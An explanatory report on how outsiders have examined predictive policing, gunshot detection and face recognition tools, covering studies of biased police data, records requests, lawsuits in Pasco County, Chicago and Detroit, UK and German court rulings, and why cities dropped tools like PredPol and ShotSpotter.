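To look for bias, the researchers raised the crime rate in the model by 5 to 10 per cent. The model then predicted more arrests in wealthier neighbourhoods and fewer in poorer ones. The researchers attribute this to police concentrating on well-off areas when crime rises, which leaves them less time for the rest of the city.

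A model's response to a simulated crime wave is weak evidence on its own, so the team also examined a real rise in crime. Crime in Chicago rises every summer, by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor areas. From 2014 to 2017, arrests per crime rose in the wealthier areas between February and the summer months, compared with the city average, and fell elsewhere. This check does not depend on the model and is the more convincing part of the study, but the result has other possible explanations. The wealthier areas include the central business district and much of the lakefront, where summer crowds may bring types of crime that more often end in arrest. The researchers also had no data on where officers were, so they inferred police movements from arrests.

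Jany reported similar results in seven other large cities, but the evidence there is weaker because the team had arrest records only for Chicago. In the other cities, it found that the model predicted fewer recorded crimes in poorer areas after a simulated rise in crime. The team attributed this to police leaving those areas, though such a drop could have many causes.

The Chicago result points to a different kind of unfairness from The Markup's study. PredPol recommended more patrols in poorer neighbourhoods, while Chattopadhyay's team found that police there responded less to rising crime. Both can be true of the same street if officers often stop people there but seldom solve burglaries. The team warned against reading its results as a reason for more enforcement in Black and Latino areas. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, another study of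 Chicago, separates the two problems by counting overestimates and underestimates for each ethnic group.

### Forecasts built on records of misconduct

Outsiders who can't see a tool's forecasts can still learn something about it by finding out how the police produced its data. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) found thirteen places where a police force had used or developed prediction software while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They compared the dates and findings of the official investigations with the public information available about the software.

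"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" found that in nine of the thirteen jurisdictions it studied, police data from the period of misconduct was available to the prediction system. The strength of the evidence varies widely among the three cases it describes in detail. In Chicago, such data went directly into the city's system. For New Orleans, the paper concludes that there was an extremely high risk that such data had been or could be used. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little was public about the software to assess the risk properly.

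Police misconduct can bias a forecast in either direction. Richardson and colleagues describe how some New York commanders, under pressure to show that crime was falling, persuaded victims not to file complaints, which would lower a model's estimate of crime in a neighbourhood. Some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, which would raise the estimate. Someone who knew only that the records were bad could not tell whether to correct them up or down.

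After a scandal, a court settlement usually requires a police force to change how its officers behave, and supervision ends once the force has complied. But the old records stay in the database, and a model trained on several years of history can still learn from them.

The study measures exposure to bad data, not its effect on forecasts. Nobody retrained a model without the suspect records to see whether its forecasts changed. The effect presumably depends on the tool. Arrests based on planted drugs would greatly affect a person-based score that counts arrests, but would hardly affect a burglary map. To test this, a researcher would need the training data, which the police forces and vendors hold.

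### Asking the police for records

Without a leak, outsiders have to rely on public records laws. The Markup and Gizmodo sent more than 100 requests to 43 agencies for data on crime, stops, arrests and the use of force. Eleven agencies supplied data on arrests, eight on stops and five on the use of force. Nearly all the agencies refused to provide logs of officers' visits to PredPol boxes. Many said they had stopped subscribing and could no longer access the logs, which left them without that evidence of how officers had used the tool. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it used the software. Its attorney cited public and officer safety, and said that, hypothetically, criminals might try to get around the forecasts.

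Without those logs, the 5.9 million forecasts show what the software recommended, but outsiders can mostly only guess how far police followed it. Only 13 of the 38 forces answered the reporters' questions, and 11 of those had stopped using PredPol. The force in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said it had never passed the forecasts on to individual officers. In the places that released arrest data, arrests in the forecast areas were about as frequent on days with a forecast as on days without one. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, or they may have patrolled the same streets every day regardless.

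A lawsuit can produce more information, but it can take years. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the New York police for records on predictive policing in June 2016. The department refused, and the centre sued that December. The police argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and compromise police methods. A state judge ordered the release of much of the material in December 2017, and the centre published a collection of the documents in July 2019. They showed that the department had tried software from three companies, including PredPol and Azavea, before building its own, and that it did not save its forecasts or log who looked at them.

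That last point limits what courts can achieve, since a judge cannot order a police force to release forecasts that no longer exist. PredPol, however, had kept nearly three years of forecasts on a server it managed carelessly, so reporters could study them long after the shifts were over.

In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition went to court in early 2018 for records on Operation LASER, but many of the programme's bulletins had not survived, so even a complete win would not have produced a full record. The Chicago Sun-Times won a file of scores, without names, from the Chicago police and reported that 85 per cent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of them with no record of violence. In 2020, the Tampa Bay Times went further and reported how officers in Pasco County, Florida, used a sheriff's list of people forecast to commit crimes. It found that deputies had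 made more than 12,500 checks on the people listed, at least one in ten of whom was a minor.

Amnesty International UK drew on freedom of information requests for *Automated Racism*, its February 2025 report on British policing. It found that at least 33 police forces had used prediction or profiling tools. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 person-based ones. Amnesty argued that the tools repeat the racial bias in police records and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces use data to make the most of limited resources, which can mean concentrating on the areas with the most reported crime. It also defended hot spot patrols as an effective deterrent.

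The reply does not address Amnesty's main point, that the records themselves may be skewed. But Amnesty's total is also less informative than it looks, because it covers practices ranging from mapping crime hot spots to scoring individuals. A survey like this can establish which forces have a tool, but whether the tool treats people unfairly depends on its inputs, its errors and what officers do with it. A force can answer a request truthfully while disclosing little about any of these.

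### Access in exchange for secrecy

Researchers who get permission can run much better tests, but permission may come with conditions. For *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) obtained PredPol box locations and crime and arrest records from a US jurisdiction of more than a million people, after promising not to name the jurisdiction.

On 20 November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used to generate their daytime boxes. Officers then received the new boxes, but PredPol kept calculating the old set as well. Jabri could therefore compare boxes produced with the same settings before the change, when officers received them, and after it, when they did not. The Markup had no such comparison in Plainfield, where police hardly ever used the forecasts.

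The boxes that officers received had about three fewer serious crimes per 1,000, with no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring boxes. This is some of the better evidence that patrolling forecast boxes deters crime. Racial gaps in arrests also widened. Arrests of white people for serious violence fell without a matching fall in arrests of Black people, and there was tentative evidence that arrests of Black people for traffic incidents rose. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, an assumption Jabri bases partly on a police official's account that the timing was random.

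Outsiders cannot easily check Jabri's account without knowing which police force it describes, and residents of the jurisdiction have no way of knowing that the finding about arrests concerns their own police. By contrast, The Markup published the code and data for its Plainfield analysis, so anyone can rerun it.

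## What courts and data protection authorities decided

Most police forces that used PredPol would not tell reporters what officers had done with it, but someone who sues a police force can ask a judge to order it to answer. Lawsuits have produced some of the clearest accounts of how officers used predictive policing tools. Judges have asked whether officers had legal grounds to knock on a door or make an arrest, and whether police had clear rules for their software and had checked it for bias. They have mostly not examined how accurate the software was.

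### A list of future offenders in Florida

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a simple algorithm to list "prolific offenders" whom it expected to commit more crimes. Many were under 18. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes how deputies visited them and their families and looked for reasons to cite them, such as long grass, a missing house number or an unvaccinated pet. Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented four residents who sued the sheriff in March 2021.

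One of them, Darlene Deegan, drew deputies' attention because the programme had flagged her son, who was addicted to opioids. For three years deputies came to her house to ask where he was, sometimes day after day. She also received $3,000 in fines for minor code violations, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

The judge dismissed the residents' equal protection claim in March 2022 because people on the list were not a group that the law specially protects and there is no fundamental right "to be free from arrest", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. Three other constitutional claims survived. Under the Fourth Amendment, a police officer may walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may, but the residents argued that the checks went far beyond that. They also argued that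 the visits interfered with family relationships, which the First Amendment protects, and took away their liberty without due process.

None of these claims required the residents to show that the algorithm was wrong, because accurate predictions would not have given deputies any more right to bang on a mother's window at night.

The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. According to Wilson, he admitted all three violations and agreed that the programme had ended and would never return. The federal court can enforce that promise. This account comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, but it quotes the agreement directly.

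The Tampa Bay Times had already reported how often deputies made these checks, and the lawsuit added evidence of what the checks were for. In one email, a deputy wrote that the aim was to get people on the list to "move away or go to prison". A colleague's performance review listed helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses as his most significant achievement, and his supervisor praised him for it. On body camera footage, one deputy told another that they would "keep on harassing them". The Los Angeles inspectors had struggled to tell whether a similar list was meant to deter offenders or remove them. Pasco deputies had stated the purpose in writing, but this came out only through the lawsuit.

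### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

In May 2020 Safarian Herring was fatally shot while riding in Michael Williams's car in Chicago. Williams, then 65, said someone had fired through an open window. Police charged him with murder that August, relying on a ShotSpotter alert that they said placed the shot inside the car. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reports that the city's contract included a warning that the system usually could not be relied on to detect shots inside vehicles. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

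SoundThinking says it contacted the prosecutors on its own initiative and told them that the acoustic evidence did not support their theory. In its statement on the settlement, SoundThinking (2026) also stresses that its system identifies gunfire, not people, and that the alert did not lead police to arrest Williams at the scene. Both points are consistent with Williams's complaint, which was against the city and its officers. They had used an alert designed for dispatching patrol cars as evidence of who fired.

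Williams sued in July 2022, and two other men joined him. Daniel Ortiz said that officers responding to an alert had handcuffed him outside a laundromat and searched his car. Derick Scruggs, a licensed armed security guard, said that officers had detained him at work as a shooting suspect. A campaign group, Lucy Parsons Labs, was also a plaintiff. The plaintiffs wanted compensation and an order to stop the city using ShotSpotter.

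To get such an order in an American federal court, people must show that they face a real and immediate threat of future injury. The leading case is *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had put in a chokehold could not get an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that police were likely to choke him again. Chicago argued that two past stops likewise failed to show a threat of future injury. In September 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected that argument in *Williams v. City of Chicago*. Ortiz and Scruggs said that they had done nothing unlawful when police stopped them and that they regularly spent time in neighbourhoods with many alerts, so they could easily be stopped again. Chicago officers had cited frequent alerts as a reason for stopping people, and the same frequency now helped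 residents establish that they could sue. But the judge was only deciding whether the claims could proceed, and had to assume that the allegations were true.

No judge decided whether the stops were legal. The mayor switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, which left little reason for an order against it. In early 2026 the city offered to let the court enter a judgment in Williams's favour for a fixed sum, and he accepted. A city spokesperson said the judgment included no finding that his claims were valid. The judgment also avoided a vote by the city council, which normally has to approve settlements above $100,000. The reported terms cover only money, so they would not limit how officers use alerts from any gunshot detector Chicago buys later.

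### Two wrongful arrests in Detroit

In 2018, someone stole from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police ran a blurry security camera image through face recognition software, which returned Robert Williams (no relation to Michael Williams) as a possible match. According to BridgeDetroit, they then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee who had watched the video but had not been there during the theft. The employee picked Williams. Police arrested him and held him for 30 hours, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

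A witness guessing at random from a six-person lineup would pick the suspect one time in six, but a witness is much more likely to pick a suspect whom the software found because he resembles the culprit. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and says it led to every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit.

Williams sued in April 2021 and settled in June 2024. The city did not admit liability, but it agreed to unusually detailed rules, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Williams v. City of Detroit* (2024):

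- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a face match, even if a witness has also picked the suspect from a lineup. They need further independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that there is reliable evidence against the suspect besides the match.
- The witness must have seen the offender in person. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect has to present them one at a time, and none may come from the face search.
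- The examiner must disclose anything that makes the picture less reliable, any editing, and how many other photographs of the same person the database holds.
- Two commanding officers must approve an arrest or warrant request that follows a match.

The number of other photographs matters because a failed match is also evidence. If the database has five photographs of a man and the software picks out only one, its failure to pick out the other four is a reason to doubt the match.

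For four years the city may not propose weakening these protections, and Williams's side can return to court if police break them. The city also had to review every case since February 2017 in which an arrest or warrant followed a face match, and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, before these rules existed, so her case offers a comparison. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025). A man had reported that a woman he had spent the day with was involved in stealing his car at gunpoint. A face search on a petrol station video returned 73 candidates. An examiner narrowed them down to Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice. The victim then picked her from a lineup that used a photograph taken eight years earlier. But both he and the man caught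 driving the car had told police that the woman was called Trinidad.

Police arrested Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, though the woman in the video was not. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, realised the mistake when she saw Woodruff, but said she could not simply disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff was released that evening on a $100,000 bond, and the charges lasted another three weeks.

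In August 2025 the judge ruled for Oliver. Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that the judge called Woodruff's experience "troubling for many reasons" but found she had not proved that police lacked probable cause. Her lawyer said he would appeal. The sequence of a match, a lineup and an arrest therefore survived a constitutional challenge, although Detroit had agreed to ban it a year earlier in negotiations with Williams.

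Face searches have become rare since then. Detroit police requested 115 in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, which BridgeDetroit says is 91 per cent fewer than in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that one of the nine produced a lead and none of them broke the policy. The department credits the stricter rules. But its chief had announced new restrictions in August 2023, during the case, so the settlement does not explain the whole fall, which had begun by 2024.

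These figures do not show whether police have made fewer mistaken arrests or left more crimes unsolved. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how often a match led to an arrest or conviction. It confirmed that it had finished the review of old cases, but could not immediately provide a summary. Unlike an individual lawsuit, that review could show how common wrongful arrests had been.

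### Why lawsuits produce documents and take years

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A judge can order a party to comply and punish it for refusing. In the Detroit case, Williams's lawyers asked the judge in April 2022 to make the city hand over material, and won that June. Their later filings included the contract with the software company, the operating procedures of the unit that ran the searches, and sworn testimony from the former police chief. In 2023 they asked for penalties, partly because, they said, the city had sent an unprepared witness.

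An inspector general can obtain many of the same documents as a plaintiff, but the Los Angeles and Chicago inspectors could only recommend changes. A plaintiff can offer to settle, and the defendant may accept new rules to avoid a trial. If a court has the power to enforce the settlement, police who break a rule may have to return to court.

Discovery is also a major reason these cases take so long. The parties in Detroit postponed the deadline for summary judgment motions (requests to decide the case without a trial) six times, from October 2022 to October 2023. The process can be hard on plaintiffs too. The judge granted the city's request that Williams undergo a mental examination.

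The payment figures below for Florida come from 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*, and those for Chicago come from WTTW News. Those for Robert Williams come from ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Those for Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police also arrested after a mistaken face match, come from Kamani's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (2026).

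| Lawsuit | Filed | Ended | Payment | Ruling on whether police acted lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasco County residents | March 2021 | December 2024 | $105,000 | None, but the sheriff admitted violations |
| Michael Williams, Chicago | July 2022 | March 2026 | $500,000 | None |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | 2020 | August 2024 | $110,000 | None |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | April 2021 | June 2024 | $300,000 | None |
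| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | 2023 | August 2025 (appeal planned) | None | In favour of the officer |

The only judge to rule on the legality of an arrest in these five cases found for the police. A plaintiff who might lose at trial has a strong reason to settle. Woodruff's lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that Detroit had offered her a settlement before the ruling, but the two sides did not agree. The kind of offer Chicago made strengthens the reason to settle, because a plaintiff who refuses it and then wins no more than the offer at trial has to pay the costs that arose after it was made.

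A defendant that settles avoids a precedent that others could use, and someone else may pay the settlement. A risk fund of the Florida sheriffs' association paid the Pasco residents, so the settlement may have had little effect on the sheriff's own budget.

People can also sue only if they know that a tool affected them. Williams and Woodruff found out because a face match identifies a specific person. A driver stopped inside a PredPol box will probably never hear about the forecast, and the officer will record some other reason for the stop. Chicago's inspectors matched 1,056 gunshot alerts to at least one stop each, but WTTW News reports payments to three people, including two men who had sued over stops. Even if lawsuits were very successful, they would therefore be a poor measure of how often a tool causes harm.

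### Live face recognition in Wales and London

British courts can review a police policy at the request of someone it has barely affected. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said he had twice been within range of South Wales Police's face recognition cameras, once while shopping before Christmas in 2017 and once outside a defence exhibition the following March. Nobody stopped or identified him, and if the cameras scanned his face, the system deleted the data almost at once.

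In *R (Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled largely in Bridges's favour. In one deployment, on a shopping street, police compared passers-by with three watchlists totalling 919 people. The software flagged ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and police made two arrests. Across about 50 deployments, it may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Under police guidance, false alerts should not exceed one in 1,000 faces, which would have allowed about 500 across those deployments.

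Bridges relied partly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Police may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules that limit their discretion. The judges found that the watchlists could include anyone about whom police wanted intelligence, and that no rule determined where the cameras could go. For example, officers did not have to believe that someone on the watchlist was likely to be there. Because of these gaps, the force's data protection assessment was also inadequate.

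Bridges lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. His lawyer said the court should consider everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because others experience it too, and that the balance was not a matter of "simple multiplication". A statistician auditing such a system would do nearly the opposite, adding up small chances of harm over many people. Bridges had challenged two particular deployments, and the judges left room for a different approach when somebody challenges a general policy.

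His most far-reaching win concerned bias. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. According to Law Gazette, the court found that South Wales Police had not done enough to make sure that the software had no racial or gender bias. The court did not find that the software was biased. Nobody knew whether it was, and the court held that the police had a duty to find out. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm for discrimination.

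Neither Bridges nor South Wales Police had the data to test whether the facial recognition software's error rates differed between groups. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, which supported Bridges, notes in the presentation *Bridges v South Wales Police* that the manufacturer's information was not available. The police had figures on the people the software had flagged, but the software had deleted the data on everybody else. If four of ten false alerts were for women, the error rate for women could be high or low, depending on how many women walked past. Deleting the faces protected privacy but made it impossible to calculate error rates by group. The National Physical Laboratory later avoided this problem by testing the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity it knew.

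The ruling allowed police to keep using live face recognition if they wrote better rules and checked for bias. The next major case challenged the rules of London's Metropolitan Police. Officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, in central London in 2024 after the system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's September 2024 policy still gave officers too much choice over when, where and against whom to use the cameras.

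The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. It found the policy compatible with the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly, as Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* explains. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the decision was set to be appealed.

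The judges wrote that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). This remark is about the arguments the court heard and is not evidence that the software treats everyone equally. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also points out that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. A police force can satisfy a court that its rules are clear without showing that its software is accurate.

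### Automated data analysis in Germany

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to link their databases and search them automatically. Police in Hesse were already doing this thousands of times a year with hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had not used its law.

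To bring their case to court, the complainants only had to show that the laws were reasonably likely to affect them. They did not have to prove that police had searched for them, which they could hardly ever have done because such searches are secret.

The court relied on the right to informational self-determination, under which people can in principle decide how others use their personal data. Police had collected the data lawfully, but the court held that analysing it automatically was a further intrusion, because combining records can reveal things that no single record contains. Police files also include victims, witnesses and people who happened to be nearby. A search for links between records could draw these people into an investigation even though police had no reason to suspect them.

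The court ruled that police need stronger grounds to use software that combines more kinds of data or uses more powerful methods. A simple search of a small set of records requires less justification than a program that looks for patterns across everything police hold or assesses how dangerous a person is. The judges also warned that self-learning systems could produce results that officials would find hard to trace, and that software could make errors or discriminate.

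Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found police data analysis provisions in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because they allowed analysis to prevent future crimes without any specific sign of danger, while placing hardly any limits on data or methods. Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its platform under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023, and its parliament passed a revised law that summer.

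The police in Hesse therefore kept the software, as South Wales Police had kept its cameras. But the ruling gave opponents of other states' systems a standard to argue from. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, a German group that had backed the original complaints, filed another against the law governing Bavaria's own Palantir-based system.

The German approach lets a court examine what a law permits before police have used it, as happened in Hamburg, instead of waiting for a wrongful arrest. But judges who review a law this way do not see how officers behave, so they would not have come across anything like the Pasco emails.

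### London's Gangs Matrix

A data protection authority can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit and can issue binding orders. The UK Information Commissioner used both powers in the case of the Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members that the Metropolitan Police set up in 2012, after riots in London the previous summer. Each person on it had a risk rating of red, amber or green. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the database listed about 3,800 people, nearly four in five of them Black.

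The commissioner's office accepted that the police had a valid reason to keep such a database, but in November 2018 it issued an enforcement notice for serious breaches of data protection law. The Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people removed from it, so people could still be monitored after police had stopped considering them gang members. The force also shared the data too freely with other organisations and had not assessed the effect on equality. The office gave the force six months to fix these problems.

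In 2017 an employee of Newham council in London emailed an unredacted version of the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, with details of more than 200 people, to 44 recipients. Rival gang members later obtained copies through social media. Some of the people listed became victims of violence that year, although the Information Commissioner could not establish that the leak was the cause. The commissioner fined the council £145,000 in 2019.

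After the enforcement notice, the musician Awate Suleiman, who had spent years trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix, took the police to court in 2022 with the campaign group Unjust. Liberty represented them. That November, shortly before the hearing, the force conceded that its operation of the Matrix was unlawful and breached the right to private life. It agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it had assessed as posing little or no risk of violence.

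The force made that concession four years after the regulator ordered it to comply with the law. The regulator mainly addressed how the police handled the data, while the lawsuit also challenged whether many of the people belonged on the list.

In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, which selects people based on their involvement in violence rather than suspected gang membership. This removes the vaguest part of the old system, a label that police could attach to someone because of their friends. But the new tool still depends on police records, and people have to find out that they are on the list before they can challenge their inclusion.

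### Defendants who ask to see the algorithm

People facing criminal charges have a different reason to ask how a tool works, because its output may help put them in prison. Two American state courts have ruled differently on such requests.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer treated the program's weighting of factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the program had calculated it.

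In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal against the use of risk scores in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the scores and the answers used to produce them, which came largely from his criminal record. It also noted that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have found that they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

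Checking the inputs helps a defendant correct only factual errors in them. If the program had counted five previous arrests when Loomis had three, he could have corrected the number, but he could not have learned whether the two extra arrests changed his score or whether the program gave too much weight to his age. A judge who reads a warning that a score may be unreliable does not learn this either, and has no way to estimate how unreliable the score is for a particular defendant.

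*State v. Arteaga* (2023) arose from the armed robbery of a shop in New Jersey. A state intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search and found no match. Detectives then sent the video to the New York police, whose analyst ran another search and suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him out from photographs. His lawyers asked for information about the software, including its error rates and source code. They also asked for the original and edited versions of the search image, the list of other candidates and the analyst's qualifications.

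The trial judge refused to order disclosure, but an appeals court ordered it in June 2023. It held that Arteaga needed the material to test whether the search was reliable and to raise doubts about the police investigation. Although the prosecution did not plan to present the match to the jury as proof of guilt, the court accepted that it mattered because the search was why Arteaga became a suspect and why the witnesses saw his photograph.

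The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, although they reflect different views of how much a person needs to know about a program to challenge it. The courts were applying different rights. Loomis had already admitted to crimes, and the law entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information. Arteaga had not been tried, and prosecutors must give a defendant evidence that could help show he is innocent. *Loomis* also comes from a state's highest court and *Arteaga* from an intermediate one, and neither ruling binds courts elsewhere.

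Much of what Arteaga asked for would have been more useful to a defence lawyer than source code. The search in Woodruff's case returned 73 candidates. A lawyer with that list could have asked why the examiner rejected the other 72, and whether any of them was called Trinidad. The code would not have answered either question. Detroit's settlement similarly requires police to give prosecutors the report on the search whenever a case that used such a search leads to charges.

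Arteaga later pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the arguments about the software. Most American criminal cases end in a plea, and a defendant jailed before trial may not want to stay in jail while lawyers argue over error rates. Disclosure also depends on the defence knowing that police used a tool. A face search leaves a record that a lawyer can request. But if an officer drives down a street because of a forecast and sees a man with a gun, the case against the man will rest on what the officer saw, and his lawyer may have no reason to ask about the forecast.

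## Which tools were stopped, changed or replaced

Los Angeles, Chicago and Santa Cruz all gave up prediction or alert tools that researchers, inspectors or campaigners had criticised. They dropped only one of these tools soon after an audit, and the others after a budget freeze, an expiring grant, an election or a wave of protest.

| Tool | What set off the change | Time since first serious criticism | Stated reason | What took its place |
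|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER offender lists, Los Angeles | Public hearing, July 2018 | 3 months | Inconsistency and loss of public trust, given months later | Checks on people on parole or probation |
| LASER patrol zones, Los Angeles | Hearing on the inspectors' review, April 2019 | 11 months | Inconsistent data | "Neighborhood Engagement Areas" |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Pandemic budget freeze, April 2020 | 23 months | Cost | Crime density maps |
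| Risk scores, Chicago | End of a federal grant, September 2019 | Just over 3 years | None in the inspectors' advisory | No new score, but home visits continued |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | Election of a mayor who had promised to end it | 3 years | Expense, and a police killing after an alert | Nothing yet, with a pilot planned |
| PredPol, Santa Cruz | Protests about policing, June 2020 | 3 years 8 months | Racial bias and damage to trust | A ban with an exception |
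| PredPol, the company | Its own decision to change its name, March 2021 | 4 years 5 months | A name to fit wider services | Geolitica, then SoundThinking |

The delays depend on which criticism counts as the first. For Los Angeles, the table uses the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's report of May 2018. For Chicago, it uses RAND's 2016 study of the risk scores and the inspectors' 2021 report on gunshot alerts. For Santa Cruz and the company, it uses Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation of October 2016.

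### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department ended its offender lists before the inspectors had started work. It told its areas to stop entering people in the database after a public hearing in July 2018, according to a footnote by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. The commission ordered the review on 14 August. The department stopped issuing the lists that month, but the public did not find out until the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Pressure from campaigners is the most likely cause, since the inspectors had not yet found anything.

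The patrol zones are the best evidence that an audit can end a programme. Commissioners discussed the inspectors' review on Tuesday 9 April 2019, and police leaders ended LASER the next day. The department's spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, said the data had been "inconsistent", which was also the inspectors' main complaint. But the coalition had asked for the review, sued for records and spoken at the hearing, so it is hard to say whether the review would have had the same effect without anyone pressing the commission to act.

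PredPol went through the same review and hearing, and the police kept it for another year. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, quoted by BuzzFeed News, chief Michel Moore ended its use immediately, citing the mayor's freeze on new contracts during the pandemic. He also cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan of the coalition did not believe him and credited years of organising, including a protest letter from 450 academics.

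The freeze explains when the department dropped the software better than why it chose the software, since a department that spends more than a billion dollars a year had plenty of other things to cut. The inspectors may have contributed to the decision by showing that nobody could measure the software's benefit, which presumably made it easier to give up. Moore gave money as his only reason.

### Chicago

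Chicago's risk scores ended on 1 November 2019, twelve weeks before the inspectors published their advisory. The police knew about the review under way, so it may have had some influence. But the federal grant had expired on 30 September, and the department had no plan for continuing the scores and no copy of the algorithm, so it would have had trouble keeping them going even after a favourable review.

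The visits that the scores had helped direct continued. The Chicago Office of Inspector General notes that police still referred people for Custom Notifications by other means, and that those people could still face harsher charges at their next arrest. The inspectors therefore asked the department to find out whether the methods officers now used could predict violence. The ACLU of Illinois welcomed the end of the scores and called for openness about the remaining tools. Dropping the model removed its stale data and errors, but outsiders now have even less to examine because an officer's hunch leaves no formula or file of scores.

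Brandon Johnson, who became mayor of Chicago in 2023, had promised during his campaign to end the city's ShotSpotter contract. OPB's *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered* (2024) reported that he had called the system expensive and said it played a "pivotal role" in the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot after responding to an alert. WBEZ (2024) reported that he would let the system run through the summer and the Democratic convention before ending it in September. Critics had taken some of their best figures from the inspectors' 2021 report, but the city decided to end the contract only after Johnson was elected.

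South Side Weekly reported that Johnson's own police superintendent and most of the city council opposed his decision to end the use of ShotSpotter, and that a working group on alternatives recommended keeping it. The month the alerts stopped, the city asked companies for information about replacement technology. Nine vendors had responded by spring 2025, but the city had still not chosen one a year later, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*.

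In May 2026 the mayor cited the University of Chicago analysis, which found that crime and response times had not risen, in support of the shutdown (McDevitt, 2026, *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call*). But in October, when he was running for re-election and under pressure from the council, his administration announced a trial of gunshot detection in six districts (WTTW News, 2026, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System in 6 South, West Side*). Nobody from the administration attended a council hearing on the subject that day (Hecke, 2026, *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*).

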